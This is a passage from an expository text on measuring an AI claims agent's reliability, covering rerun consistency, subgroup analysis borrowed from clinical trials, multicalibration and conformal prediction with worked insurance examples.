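- Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three from 61% to 56%. They made almost no difference to Kimi 2.5.
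- Clearer instructions raised the same share for the GPT-5 agent from 45% to 58%. The researchers wrote them with the grading scripts at hand, so the agent learned more exactly what the grader would check.

The last result suggests that clarifying the instructions could be an easy fix for some instability. If the claims agent sometimes pays Ortega and sometimes asks for receipts, the insurer's instructions may not specify when an invoice is enough.

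Averages can hide such instability completely. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical rounds, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail and as many went the other way. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore compare conditions task by task with McNemar's test. If b tasks become reliably solved after a change and c tasks stop being so, the test statistic is

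(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose rewording the messages in 200 claim files makes the agent reliable on 10 files where it was unreliable before, and unreliable on 30 where it was reliable. McNemar's statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10), or 10. If the rewording were equally likely to cause either change, a value at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

More recent models still show large gaps between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks all 20 times, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in single runs, with 58.3%, but second in solving tasks all 20 times, with 46.9%. An insurer choosing a model by single-run scores could easily overlook it. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long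 chains of calls to other software, every model solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five runs, but the share solved in all five ranged from 42% to 86%.

The gap is smaller on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A model counted as reliable on a family only if it answered all four questions correctly in each of four runs, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

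If every run had carried the same independent 3% risk of failure, they would have managed only about 61%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% does not apply to everyday use. There is also no comparable human figure. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but they tried each one only once and never saw the variants.

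### What agreement between runs is worth

Suppose the insurer does not know the right decision on a new file and runs Agent B on it five times. The agent can only pay or refuse. Before any runs, the chance that a single decision will be right is 90%.

If the five runs disagree, the file must be one of those on which the agent is right half the time, so the chance that its decision is right falls to 50%. If they agree, the chance rises to about 97%, because all five runs will be right on 82.5% of files and all five wrong on 2.5%, and 82.5 / 85 is 0.97. More runs add little, because the agent is always wrong on 2% of files. Even if a thousand runs agree, the chance cannot rise above 82 / 84, or 97.6%. Agreement is no evidence that Agent A is right, because its runs always agree, including on the one file in ten that it gets wrong.

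Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence against trusting the agent on a particular file. Agreement is weaker evidence for trusting it when more of its errors are systematic, and strong models seem to make many such errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models took the American law school admission test five times. When they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer every time. Taking GPT-5's most common answer instead of its first corrected its answers to only 18 of 1,037 questions.

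A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer across runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two sizes of the model Qwen3 answer the same problems eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so this is not an argument for switching it off, but reruns are less likely to expose the errors that remain.

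Changing the input can reveal instability that identical reruns miss. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a test that shuffled the answer options in a small set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 56% of the questions. Althoubi quotes another result from this research, that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of such questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

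Agreement across altered versions of the Ortega file would be better evidence than agreement across identical copies. But neither this nor a second opinion from another model would prove the decision right, since different models can fail on the same case. In one family of spatial puzzles, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models from three companies failed the same variant, while nearly all runs on the other three versions succeeded. The insurer can find out how often its agent makes such errors only by testing it on files whose right answers are known.

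## Testing performance in groups of similar cases

The files with known answers that are most relevant to the Ortega claim are those for similar claims. This suggests measuring the agent's performance on groups of similar claims, a middle course between the overall average and the single case. The insurer defines the groups before it sees any results, measures the agent's error rate in each, and uses the results from all the groups to make the estimates for small groups more stable.

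Medical researchers have long studied such groups, which they call subgroups. A drug trial reports an average effect, but doctors also want to know whether the drug works better for some patients, such as women or people with severe disease. The answers have often been wrong. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues name chance as the main reason in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). Anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an apparent difference, even if the treatment works equally well for everyone.

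### Comparing effects in two groups

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 5 percentage points in men and 3 points in women, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The effect in men is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the effect in women is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and isn't significant. These results don't show that the drug works only in men, because the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points.

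That does not follow, because the two estimates are only 2 points apart. An interaction test divides this difference by its own standard error:

z = (effect in men − effect in women) / √(SE²_men + SE²_women) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.7

If the drug worked equally well in both sexes, a gap at least this wide would still occur almost half the time. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2009) explains that testing each group separately does not show whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

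Interaction tests need a lot of data. In the example, the standard error is 1.4 points for the overall effect and 2.8 points for the difference between the sexes. The trial would need four times as many patients to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

False subgroup findings can affect treatment for decades. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 people, only 179 of them women. The trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, or mini-stroke. The FDA approved aspirin for men after such attacks but did not approve it for women until 1998.

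### Aspirin and star signs

ISIS-2 was a randomized trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Its researchers published a deliberately absurd subgroup analysis to show how unreliable such results can be. They divided the patients by astrological sign, looked for the signs with the least promising results, and combined those. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the deaths within a month:

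| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but it seemed useless for Libras and Geminis. Among Capricorns, it appeared to halve the death rate.

This result was a fluke, but an interaction test alone would not have shown that. SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart* quotes the original paper, which reported a 9% increase in deaths for Libra and Gemini, with a standard error of 13 points, and a 28% reduction for the other signs, with a standard error of 5. The 37-point gap is 2.7 standard errors. If the two groups had been chosen in advance, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked the worst-looking of the 66 possible pairs of signs.

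Peto usually advises assuming that the overall proportional effect holds in every subgroup and giving little weight to each subgroup's own result. He would take a subgroup finding somewhat more seriously if the researchers had named that one subgroup in advance and predicted the direction of the difference.

### Judging a claimed difference

Researchers rarely run a second trial to check a subgroup finding, so readers have to judge it on the evidence available. Schandelmaier and colleagues developed a checklist for this, called ICEMAN. It has five main questions for a single trial, and the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), illustrates them with real cases:

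| Question | Most convincing answer | A claim that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | They expected a drug for septic shock to help most in severe cases, but it seemed to help more in milder ones |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | A related trial found the same difference | A drug seemed to work better in one type of breast cancer, but three related trials pointed the other way |
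| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | A p-value of 0.005 or less | A trial of prostate surgery suggested benefits in two subgroups, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.08 |
| Did they test only a few features, or correct for the number? | Three or fewer, or a correction | A trial of artery surgery tested more than 20 features, and a later trial contradicted its finding |
| If the feature is a number, such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cutoff? | They used the full range of values | A cancer trial chose the cutoff that gave the largest difference |

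Evaluators should also check first that the feature defining a group was known before treatment began. In one trial, intensive insulin seemed to raise the death rate among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and to lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable. Similarly, the insurer should not define a group as "claims on which the agent took more than 20 steps", because the agent's own behavior affects the number of steps.

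The checklist gives one of four credibility ratings, from very low to high, which correspond roughly to a chance of under 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or over 75% that the difference is real. Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary and that there may never be enough repeated trials to check the percentages. The checklist is still useful because the p-value counts no more than the other answers. The difference between star signs does fairly well on the interaction test, but it was not predicted and no earlier evidence supports it.

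The manual gives a moderate rating to a finding about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour of injury, but seemed to raise them by 44% when given after three hours. The interaction test gave a p-value below 0.0001, and the researchers had chosen the time limits in advance, but they had little earlier evidence.

Most claims of subgroup effects in large cancer trials have low credibility. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 large trials published between 2004 and 2020 that reported subgroup results. Together, the trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, but only one trial (0.3%) controlled the rate of false positives across its tests, and only 17% reported an interaction test. Reports of 55 trials made 101 claims that the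 treatment worked differently in different groups. By the ICEMAN criteria, 68% of these claims had low credibility, 25% very low, 7% moderate and none high.

Researchers ran about two more subgroup analyses on average in trials that missed their main goal, which suggests that some were looking for a positive result in a subgroup. But 85% of the trials made no claim of a difference, and some researchers may have run the analyses only to check that the effect was consistent. A claim with low credibility could also still be true.

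A second trial is a harder test of a subgroup result. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five stroke treatments that showed no significant benefit overall but looked promising in one subgroup. Researchers then tested each treatment again in that subgroup. Four of the new trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth stopped early and its results were never published. One of the original trials had examined 15 subgroup features, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

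Bath and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often such findings fail. One of the findings may have been partly right, with a real benefit that was smaller than the first trial suggested. Surgery for bleeding near the surface of the brain reduced the odds of a poor outcome by 31% in the first trial's subgroup and by 14% in the second trial. Combined, the two results give a 22% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 39%.

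Some subgroup differences have a good biological explanation. The cancer drug panitumumab blocks a growth signal that passes through proteins called RAS, so a mutation in a RAS gene might change the drug's effect. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) cites a bowel cancer trial in which the drug lowered the death rate by 22% in patients without such mutations and raised it by 25% in patients with them. The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.01. Applying the average effect to every patient in this case could lead to avoidable deaths.

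### Predicting benefit from risk

We can infer little about one patient from even a real difference between men and women, because patients also differ in age, medical history and test results. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining these features into a prediction of the patient's risk of a bad outcome without treatment. Risk matters because a treatment that prevents the same fraction of bad outcomes at every level of risk prevents more of them among patients at higher risk.

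Suppose an operation cuts the risk of death by a quarter but causes a serious complication in 2% of patients. For a patient whose risk of death falls from 40% to 30%, the gain of 10 percentage points easily outweighs the 2% risk of a complication. For a patient whose risk falls from 4% to 3%, the gain is only 1 point, and the operation may not be worthwhile. The proportional effect is the same for both patients, so an interaction test would find no difference in it.

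Researchers first choose a model that predicts the bad outcome, preferably one built on other data. They then group the trial's patients by predicted risk and compare treated and untreated patients within each group. If no outside model exists, they can build one from all the trial's patients, ignoring who received the treatment. Building it from only the untreated patients is risky, because the model will fit them better than the treated patients and can create a false difference.

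In large trials, bad outcomes are often 5 to 20 times as common in the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk as in the quarter at lowest risk, according to *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*. Kent and colleagues give the example of RITA-3, a trial of invasive treatment for acute heart disease, in which the benefits outweighed the harms for high-risk patients but low-risk patients did not benefit.

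Kent and colleagues are more cautious about models that search the trial data for features that change the treatment's effect. Such models can appear to find benefits and harms even when the treatment does nothing. The panel would include such a feature only if it does well on criteria such as ICEMAN's. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that most trial reports still compare subgroups one feature at a time, despite this advice.

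### Where an AI system makes its errors

A trial's subgroup analysis looks for groups in which a treatment has a different effect. The insurer usually just wants to know where the agent's error rate is high, which takes less data. With 2,000 claims in two equal groups and an error rate near 6%, the difference between the groups' error rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the insurer instead gave half of each group's claims to its staff, to see where the agent improves on them most, the difference between the groups' improvements would have a standard error of about 2.1 points.

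Some cases are much harder than others, so Peto's advice to trust the overall result is a poor default for error rates, though it makes sense for many drugs. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested AI systems on the diagnosis of rare diseases. For the rarest ones, small language models ranked the right disease first in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases, compared with about 24% for a system based on document retrieval.

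The same research shows that the method of averaging matters. A few famous diseases supply most of the cases in the less rare categories, so an average over cases mainly reflects those diseases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 insurance claims are for burst pipes, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. The other 100 are split evenly among ten unusual types, and the agent gets 30% of each type wrong. The error rate is 4.8% if every claim counts equally and 27% if every type does. The average over claims is useful for predicting the total number of errors, but the average over types better reflects how the agent copes with variety.

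Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, propose two measures for rare cases. They begin with a 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after a short course of an antibiotic for acne. The hospital's AI warning system, trained largely on more common causes of lung failure, never raised an alert. The first measure is the rare case performance gap:

gap = performance on common cases − performance on rare cases

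If the claims agent is right on 98.3% of routine files and 55% of complicated ones, the gap is about 43 points. The second measure, the rare-case calibration error, compares the system's stated confidence with how often it is right on rare cases. If the agent reports 90% confidence on each complicated claim, the error is 35 points, and staff who trust that confidence will check too few of those claims.

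The insurer should report both error rates, not just the gap between them, since the gap also narrows when the agent gets worse at routine claims. It must also decide which rare cases to measure separately. Azhir and colleagues suggest weighting each case by a score for its clinical importance divided by how common it is. They acknowledge that these weights are value judgments and want clinicians, patients and ethicists to help set them.

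Measuring performance on rare cases is difficult even with a large test set. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) set a cutoff in advance and called a finding rare if it appeared in under 1% of images. Some findings had only 3 to 21 positive images in a dataset. With three positives, a single miss lowers the detection rate from 100% to 67%.

### Groups nobody thought to name

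A system may do badly on a group that the data doesn't label, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. The test data marked only whether a lung had collapsed, not whether the patient had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The program did much worse on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis.

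To look for hidden groups, the insurer's staff can read the 120 files the agent got wrong and note what they have in common. Suppose 14 of them contain a handwritten invoice. This means little until staff also count the files with handwritten invoices among the 1,880 the agent got right. If they find 26, the agent was wrong on 14 of 40 such files, or 35%.

That figure is probably too high, because staff noticed the feature by looking at errors. They may have considered dozens of other features without writing them down, much as the ISIS-2 researchers looked through all 12 star signs. The insurer should therefore test the finding on new claims with handwritten invoices. In the meantime, it can send such claims to staff, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

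### Forty groups of fifty files

Naming more groups in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the insurer splits its 2,000 files into 40 equal groups, each has only 50. By the zero-failure formula, a group with no errors in its 50 files could still have a true error rate as high as 5.8%, barely below the overall 6%.

Chance also makes identical groups look different. If the true error rate were exactly 6% in all 40 groups, about two of them would be expected to have no errors and about three to have six or more, an error rate of at least 12%. If the insurer tested every group at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

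1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each group a threshold of 0.125%. A group of 50 would then need at least ten errors to raise an alarm. But this makes real problems easy to miss. A group with a true error rate of 15% would have fewer than ten errors about four times out of five. A better plan is to use the first test to pick out suspicious groups and then check new files only from those groups.

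For estimating the rates themselves, the insurer can use shrinkage, as the doctor did for the patient with back pain. Statisticians also call this partial pooling. Suppose the 40 measured error rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 3.4 points, so the true rates probably have a standard deviation of about 3, because √(4.5² − 3.4²) ≈ 3. The weight on a group's own result is then

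3² / (3² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.44

and the overall rate of 6% gets the rest. The estimate for a group with no errors rises from 0% to 3.3%, and the estimate for a group with ten errors falls from 20% to about 12%.

| Estimate used for each group | Typical distance from the true rate |
|---|---|
| The group's own error rate | 3.4 points |
| 6% for every group | 3.0 points |
| Partial pooling | 2.2 points |

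With groups this small, estimating a separate rate for each group is less accurate than using the overall rate for all of them. Partial pooling is more accurate than either, but it can hide a terrible group by pulling its estimate toward the average. As with the back-pain patient, it is unsuitable for a group already known to be unusual. The insurer also cannot use a pooled estimate of 3.3% as proof that a group meets a 4% limit, because the estimate is typically off by more than 2 percentage points.

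Finer groups help only while the differences they reveal are larger than the noise they add. Suppose the insurer splits a group of n files, with an error rate near p, into two equal halves and uses each half's own rate. This improves accuracy on average only if the true rates of the halves differ by more than

2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 6% error rate, the 95% margin of error is 1.5 points for a group of 1,000 files but almost 5 points for a group of 100. Partial pooling reduces the harm from splitting files into unnecessary groups, but it cannot supply missing data. If the groups had only ten files each and their true error rates varied as before, a group's own result would get a weight of just 14% in its estimate.

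### Correcting forecasts in overlapping groups

The 40 groups do not overlap, but real categories do. The Ortega claim is both a water-damage claim and a claim over $20,000. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles such overlaps by giving each claim a single forecast of the agent's chance of error. The forecasts must be accurate on average in every named group, at every forecast level:

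| actual error rate − average forecast | ≤ α

Here α is the tolerance. The requirement applies at each forecast level separately because errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out. A model could forecast a 10% chance of error for water-damage claims that are always decided correctly and a 2% chance for ones that are often decided wrongly, and still have the correct average for water damage.

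Suppose the insurer names two groups, water damage and claims over $20,000, and also checks all claims together. It sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points, ignores any combination of group and forecast level with fewer than 100 files, and starts with a forecast of 6% for every claim. It then repeatedly finds the combination with the most serious mismatch, based on both the size of the mismatch and the number of files, and changes those forecasts to the combination's actual error rate.

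1. The 150 claims over $20,000 have a forecast of 6% and an actual error rate of 20%. The insurer raises their forecasts to 20%.
2. Of the 400 water-damage claims, 390 still have a forecast of 6%. The agent was wrong on 11 of them, or 2.8%, so the insurer lowers their forecasts to 2.8%.
3. The remaining 1,460 claims have a forecast of 6% and 79 errors, or 5.4%. This is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

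Like the loop that reconciles two models, the procedure eventually stops because every correction lowers the Brier score. When it stops, no combination with enough files is off by more than the tolerance, but this guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody named. The guarantee holds for the files the insurer used. It extends to new claims only if they come from the same stream and the insurer had enough data, so a final check on fresh files is advisable.

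The number of groups has little effect on how much data the insurer needs, because every file counts toward all the groups it belongs to. To estimate a 6% error rate to within 2 points with 95% confidence, the insurer needs about 540 files. Achieving that accuracy in 1,000 combinations at once takes only about four times as many files in each. Group size matters far more. If a combination covers 1% of claims, the insurer must check about 54,000 randomly chosen claims to find 540 in it. Group-wise conformal methods, which set a separate error guarantee for each named group, also need enough files in every group.

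The Ortega claim belongs to both groups and gets a forecast of 20%. If the insurer had started with water damage, the forecast would have been 3%, and the result would still have met every requirement. Only ten files are in both groups, too few for the procedure to check. But if the insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, about 500 will be for water damage over $20,000, and staff could check every one.

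## Attaching an error guarantee to each output

A forecast of a 20% chance that the agent is wrong about Ortega doesn't show how far off the agent might be. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, such as a range of repair costs, that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s. It works with any model, as long as the past cases and the new one are exchangeable.

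### From 199 misses to a range

Suppose the claims agent also estimates what each repair will cost. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, needs a calibration set of past cases with known outcomes that the model wasn't trained on. The insurer has 199 such claims and accepts a 10% error rate.

1. It chooses a score that measures how badly an estimate misses. Here the score is the difference in dollars between the estimate and the final bill.
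2. It computes the score for each of the 199 claims.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 180th. Suppose this is $640.
4. For a new claim, it returns every amount that would have a score of $640 or less. An estimate of $4,200 becomes a range from $3,560 to $4,840.

With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the score to take is number

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

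which here is 0.9 × 200 = 180.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new claim's miss, which nobody knows yet, with the 199 old ones from smallest to largest. If the 200 claims are exchangeable and no two misses are equal, the new miss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. If it is below $640, at most 179 old misses are smaller, so its rank is 180 or lower. If it is above $640, at least 180 old misses are smaller, so its rank is 181 or higher. The range therefore contains the true bill exactly when the rank is 180 or lower, which happens with probability 180/200, or 90%.

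In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise this chance.

The proof does not depend on how good the estimates are. A poor model produces wide ranges, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. The size of the calibration set matters more, because a 10% error rate requires at least nine files and a 1% error rate at least 99. With fewer files, k is larger than n, and the method must return an infinite range.

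The insurer must also choose its model before it uses the calibration files, and it needs separate files for making that choice. Suppose it has two models, picks the one with the smaller errors on the 199 files, and then calibrates on the same files. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model's errors on those files may have been smaller partly by luck, and its errors on new claims will then tend to be larger.

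### Choosing the score

A margin of $640 is too wide for a cracked phone and too narrow for a burnt warehouse. The insurer can instead measure each miss as a percentage of the estimate. If the 180th smallest miss is 15%, an estimate of $4,200 gets a margin of $630 and an estimate of $26,000 gets $3,900. Both scores give 90% coverage overall, but the percentage score gives more useful ranges. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

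The same steps work when the answer comes from a short list. Suppose the agent gives each of its four possible actions a probability, and the score is 1 minus the probability of the right action. If the 180th smallest score is 0.85, the system returns every action with a probability of at least 15%. A file with 92% on paying gets the set {pay}. A file with 45% on paying, 40% on asking for documents, 10% on refusing and 5% on referring gets {pay, ask for documents}. Staff can see from the second set that the agent has not settled on one action, which helps in deciding whether it should decline.

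Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that ranking answers by their true probability given the case produces the smallest sets on average, among all methods whose coverage holds for any exchangeable data. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice the insurer can shrink its sets by improving the agent's probability estimates.

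### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. Its 199 files set the margin at $640, and the long-run coverage of that margin may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when the files are independent draws from one source and there are no ties, this coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With 199 files, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, so coverage usually lies between 86% and 94%. With 1,999 files, it is 0.7 points. An insurer that wants 95% confidence that its own coverage is at least 90% can set the margin at the 187th smallest miss instead of the 180th.

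The 90% is also an average over claims. Statisticians call it marginal coverage, the share of all cases in which the set contains the truth. Conditional coverage is the same share among only the cases with exactly the same features as the one at hand. Suppose 5% of claims involve hidden structural damage, and the range never contains the true bill for any of them. Overall coverage can still reach 90% if the range contains the true bill for 94.7% of the other claims, because 0.95 × 94.7% ≈ 90%.

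The uncovered cases can be the ones that matter most. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, the ones a company will spend money on.

### Why no method can guarantee 90% for every case

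Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when features vary continuously, ranges must be infinitely long on average to guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data.

The proof compares the real world with a hypothetical one. In the real world, the chance that another claim has exactly the same features as the Ortega claim, down to the second it arrived, is zero. The hypothetical world is identical except that one claim in a billion has exactly these features and a bill of $1 million. Every claim with these features in that world costs $1 million, so a method with the guarantee must include $1 million in its range for such claims at least 90% of the time. But a few thousand calibration files would almost certainly look the same in both worlds. The method would then give the same range in both, so it must include $1 million just as often in the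 real world. The same argument works for any other amount, however large, and a range that has to contain each possible amount at least 90% of the time has infinite average length.

The theorem also prevents a method from giving narrow ranges on well-behaved data and wide ones only on strange data, because the method has to allow for the second world whatever its data look like. On average, the method can do no better than a procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible amount 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

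Returning a short list of answers does not solve the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, where features vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must return at least 90% of all possible answers on average. The agent has four possible actions, so the method would have to return an average of at least 3.6 of them per claim.

The same problem arises for the effect of a decision on a single case, such as how much the insurer would save by asking Ortega for receipts instead of paying at once. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves that ranges for such effects also have infinite expected length unless the analyst adds further assumptions. This holds even if both actions are possible for every kind of case and the choice between them is as good as random among cases with the same features. One reason is Holland's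 problem, that nobody observes both outcomes for the same case.

Stronger assumptions make conditional coverage possible. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the textbook prediction interval. If repair bills rise in a straight line with each feature, and the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, that interval has exactly 90% coverage for every claim. A weaker assumption is that outcomes change smoothly as features change. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) proves that under conditions of this kind, a two-stage method brings coverage close to the target at every point at once, and that no method can do so at a faster rate. The insurer can't confirm from its files that outcomes change smoothly, and one overlooked clause in a policy can change the right payment from $26,000 to nothing.

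According to *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, 2026), the shortfall when coverage varies between cases has three parts: error in estimating the score, error from a limited calibration set, and a mismatch intrinsic to the method. Collecting more calibration files reduces the second part but doesn't fix a score that treats phones and warehouses alike.

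### The price of covering every large group

If single cases are too much to ask, the insurer might settle for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its claims. One way to get this is to demand much higher coverage overall. If the ranges miss only 0.5% of all claims, then even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the total, they amount to 5% of that group. In general, an overall error rate of

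α × d

ensures an error rate of at most α in every group with a share of at least d.

Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous features and without assumptions about the data, no method can do substantially better, although occasionally returning no range at all helps slightly. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group that makes up a tenth of patients therefore means giving everyone ranges as wide as those with 99.5% coverage. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, those ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. The calibration set also needs at least 199 cases instead of 19. Protecting every group that makes up a hundredth of patients requires overall coverage of 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 cases.

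The reason is that "every group" includes very odd groups. Suppose a method misses 5% of all claims. No two claims have exactly the same features, so some contrived rule might pick out just the claims the method misses. Adding an equal number of covered claims would give a group containing 10% of all claims, with 50% coverage.

A patient wants the range to be right for people of similar age and health, not for an arbitrary list of strangers. Barber and colleagues therefore also study guarantees for a restricted collection of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. How useful the ranges can be depends on how finely the collection can divide the cases. If its groups can separate almost any 2n + 2 cases in every possible way, where n is the number of past cases, the insurer is back to the 99.5% ranges. (The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the guarantee.)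 If the collection is simple compared with the amount of data, useful ranges are possible.

### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest collection consists of a few groups that don't overlap. The insurer runs the same procedure separately in each group, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction after the painter of rectangles. Suppose it divides its 2,000 checked files by whether the claim is for water damage and whether it is over $20,000:

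| Group | Files | Miss to take | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,460 | 1,315th smallest | $480 |
| Water damage, up to $20,000 | 390 | 352nd smallest | $560 |
| Other damage, over $20,000 | 140 | 127th smallest | $5,200 |
| Water damage, over $20,000 | 10 | 10th smallest (the largest) | $7,900 |

Each margin now has at least 90% coverage in its own group, by the same rank argument. A single margin for all claims would have been too wide for most of them and far too narrow for the large ones.

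The Ortega claim falls in the last row, where the guarantee is weakest in practice. Ten files are just enough for a 10% error rate, but the margin depends entirely on the worst miss among them, and the chance that the margin's long-run coverage is below 80% is about one in ten. A 5% error rate would require 19 files in the group, and with only ten the method would return an infinite range.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) proves that separate calibration also preserves coverage however the groups' shares change, as long as the scores within each group keep their distribution. If large claims rise from 7.5% to 20% of the total, the margins in the table remain valid. A jump in plumbers' prices would invalidate them because it changes the misses within the groups.

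Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the groups can depend on the right answer. An insurer worried about wrongful refusals could require 90% coverage among claims it should pay, and separately among claims it should refuse. It doesn't know which kind a new claim is, so it tests each candidate action against past files where that action was right. An action with fewer than nine such files will always be in the set, because that is too little evidence to exclude it.

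### Overlapping groups and expected shifts

Dividing claims into separate groups soon leaves very few claims in some groups. Often the insurer only needs one guarantee for water-damage claims as a group and another for large claims as a group, without a guarantee for each combination.

Barber and colleagues handle overlaps by computing the margin that each group needs and giving every claim the widest margin among its groups. This is safe, but Gibbs and colleagues object that the ranges can be much too wide and hard to compute. Their own method fits one formula for the margin. For the insurer, it might be

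margin = $450 + $60 if water damage + $5,000 if over $20,000

which gives $5,510 for Ortega.

To find these numbers, the method minimizes a total penalty based on the gap between each calibration file's miss and its margin. With a 10% error rate, each dollar by which a miss exceeds the margin adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.1. Suppose 15 of a group's 100 files have misses above the margin. Raising the group's margin by $1 removes 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 from the penalty and adds 85 × 0.1 = 8.5, so the method raises the margin. With ten files above the margin, both amounts are 9, and the method leaves the margin unchanged. The same balance has to hold in every named group at once, so each group ends up with about 10% of its files above the margin. Statisticians call this kind of fit quantile regression.

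Gibbs and colleagues also include the new claim in the fit. They don't know its miss, so they try out possible values and keep every repair cost whose miss stays within the fitted margin. Including the claim puts it on an equal footing with the calibration files, and this is what makes the guarantee exact. For every named group G, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if the scores vary continuously it is at most

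1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of cases in G)

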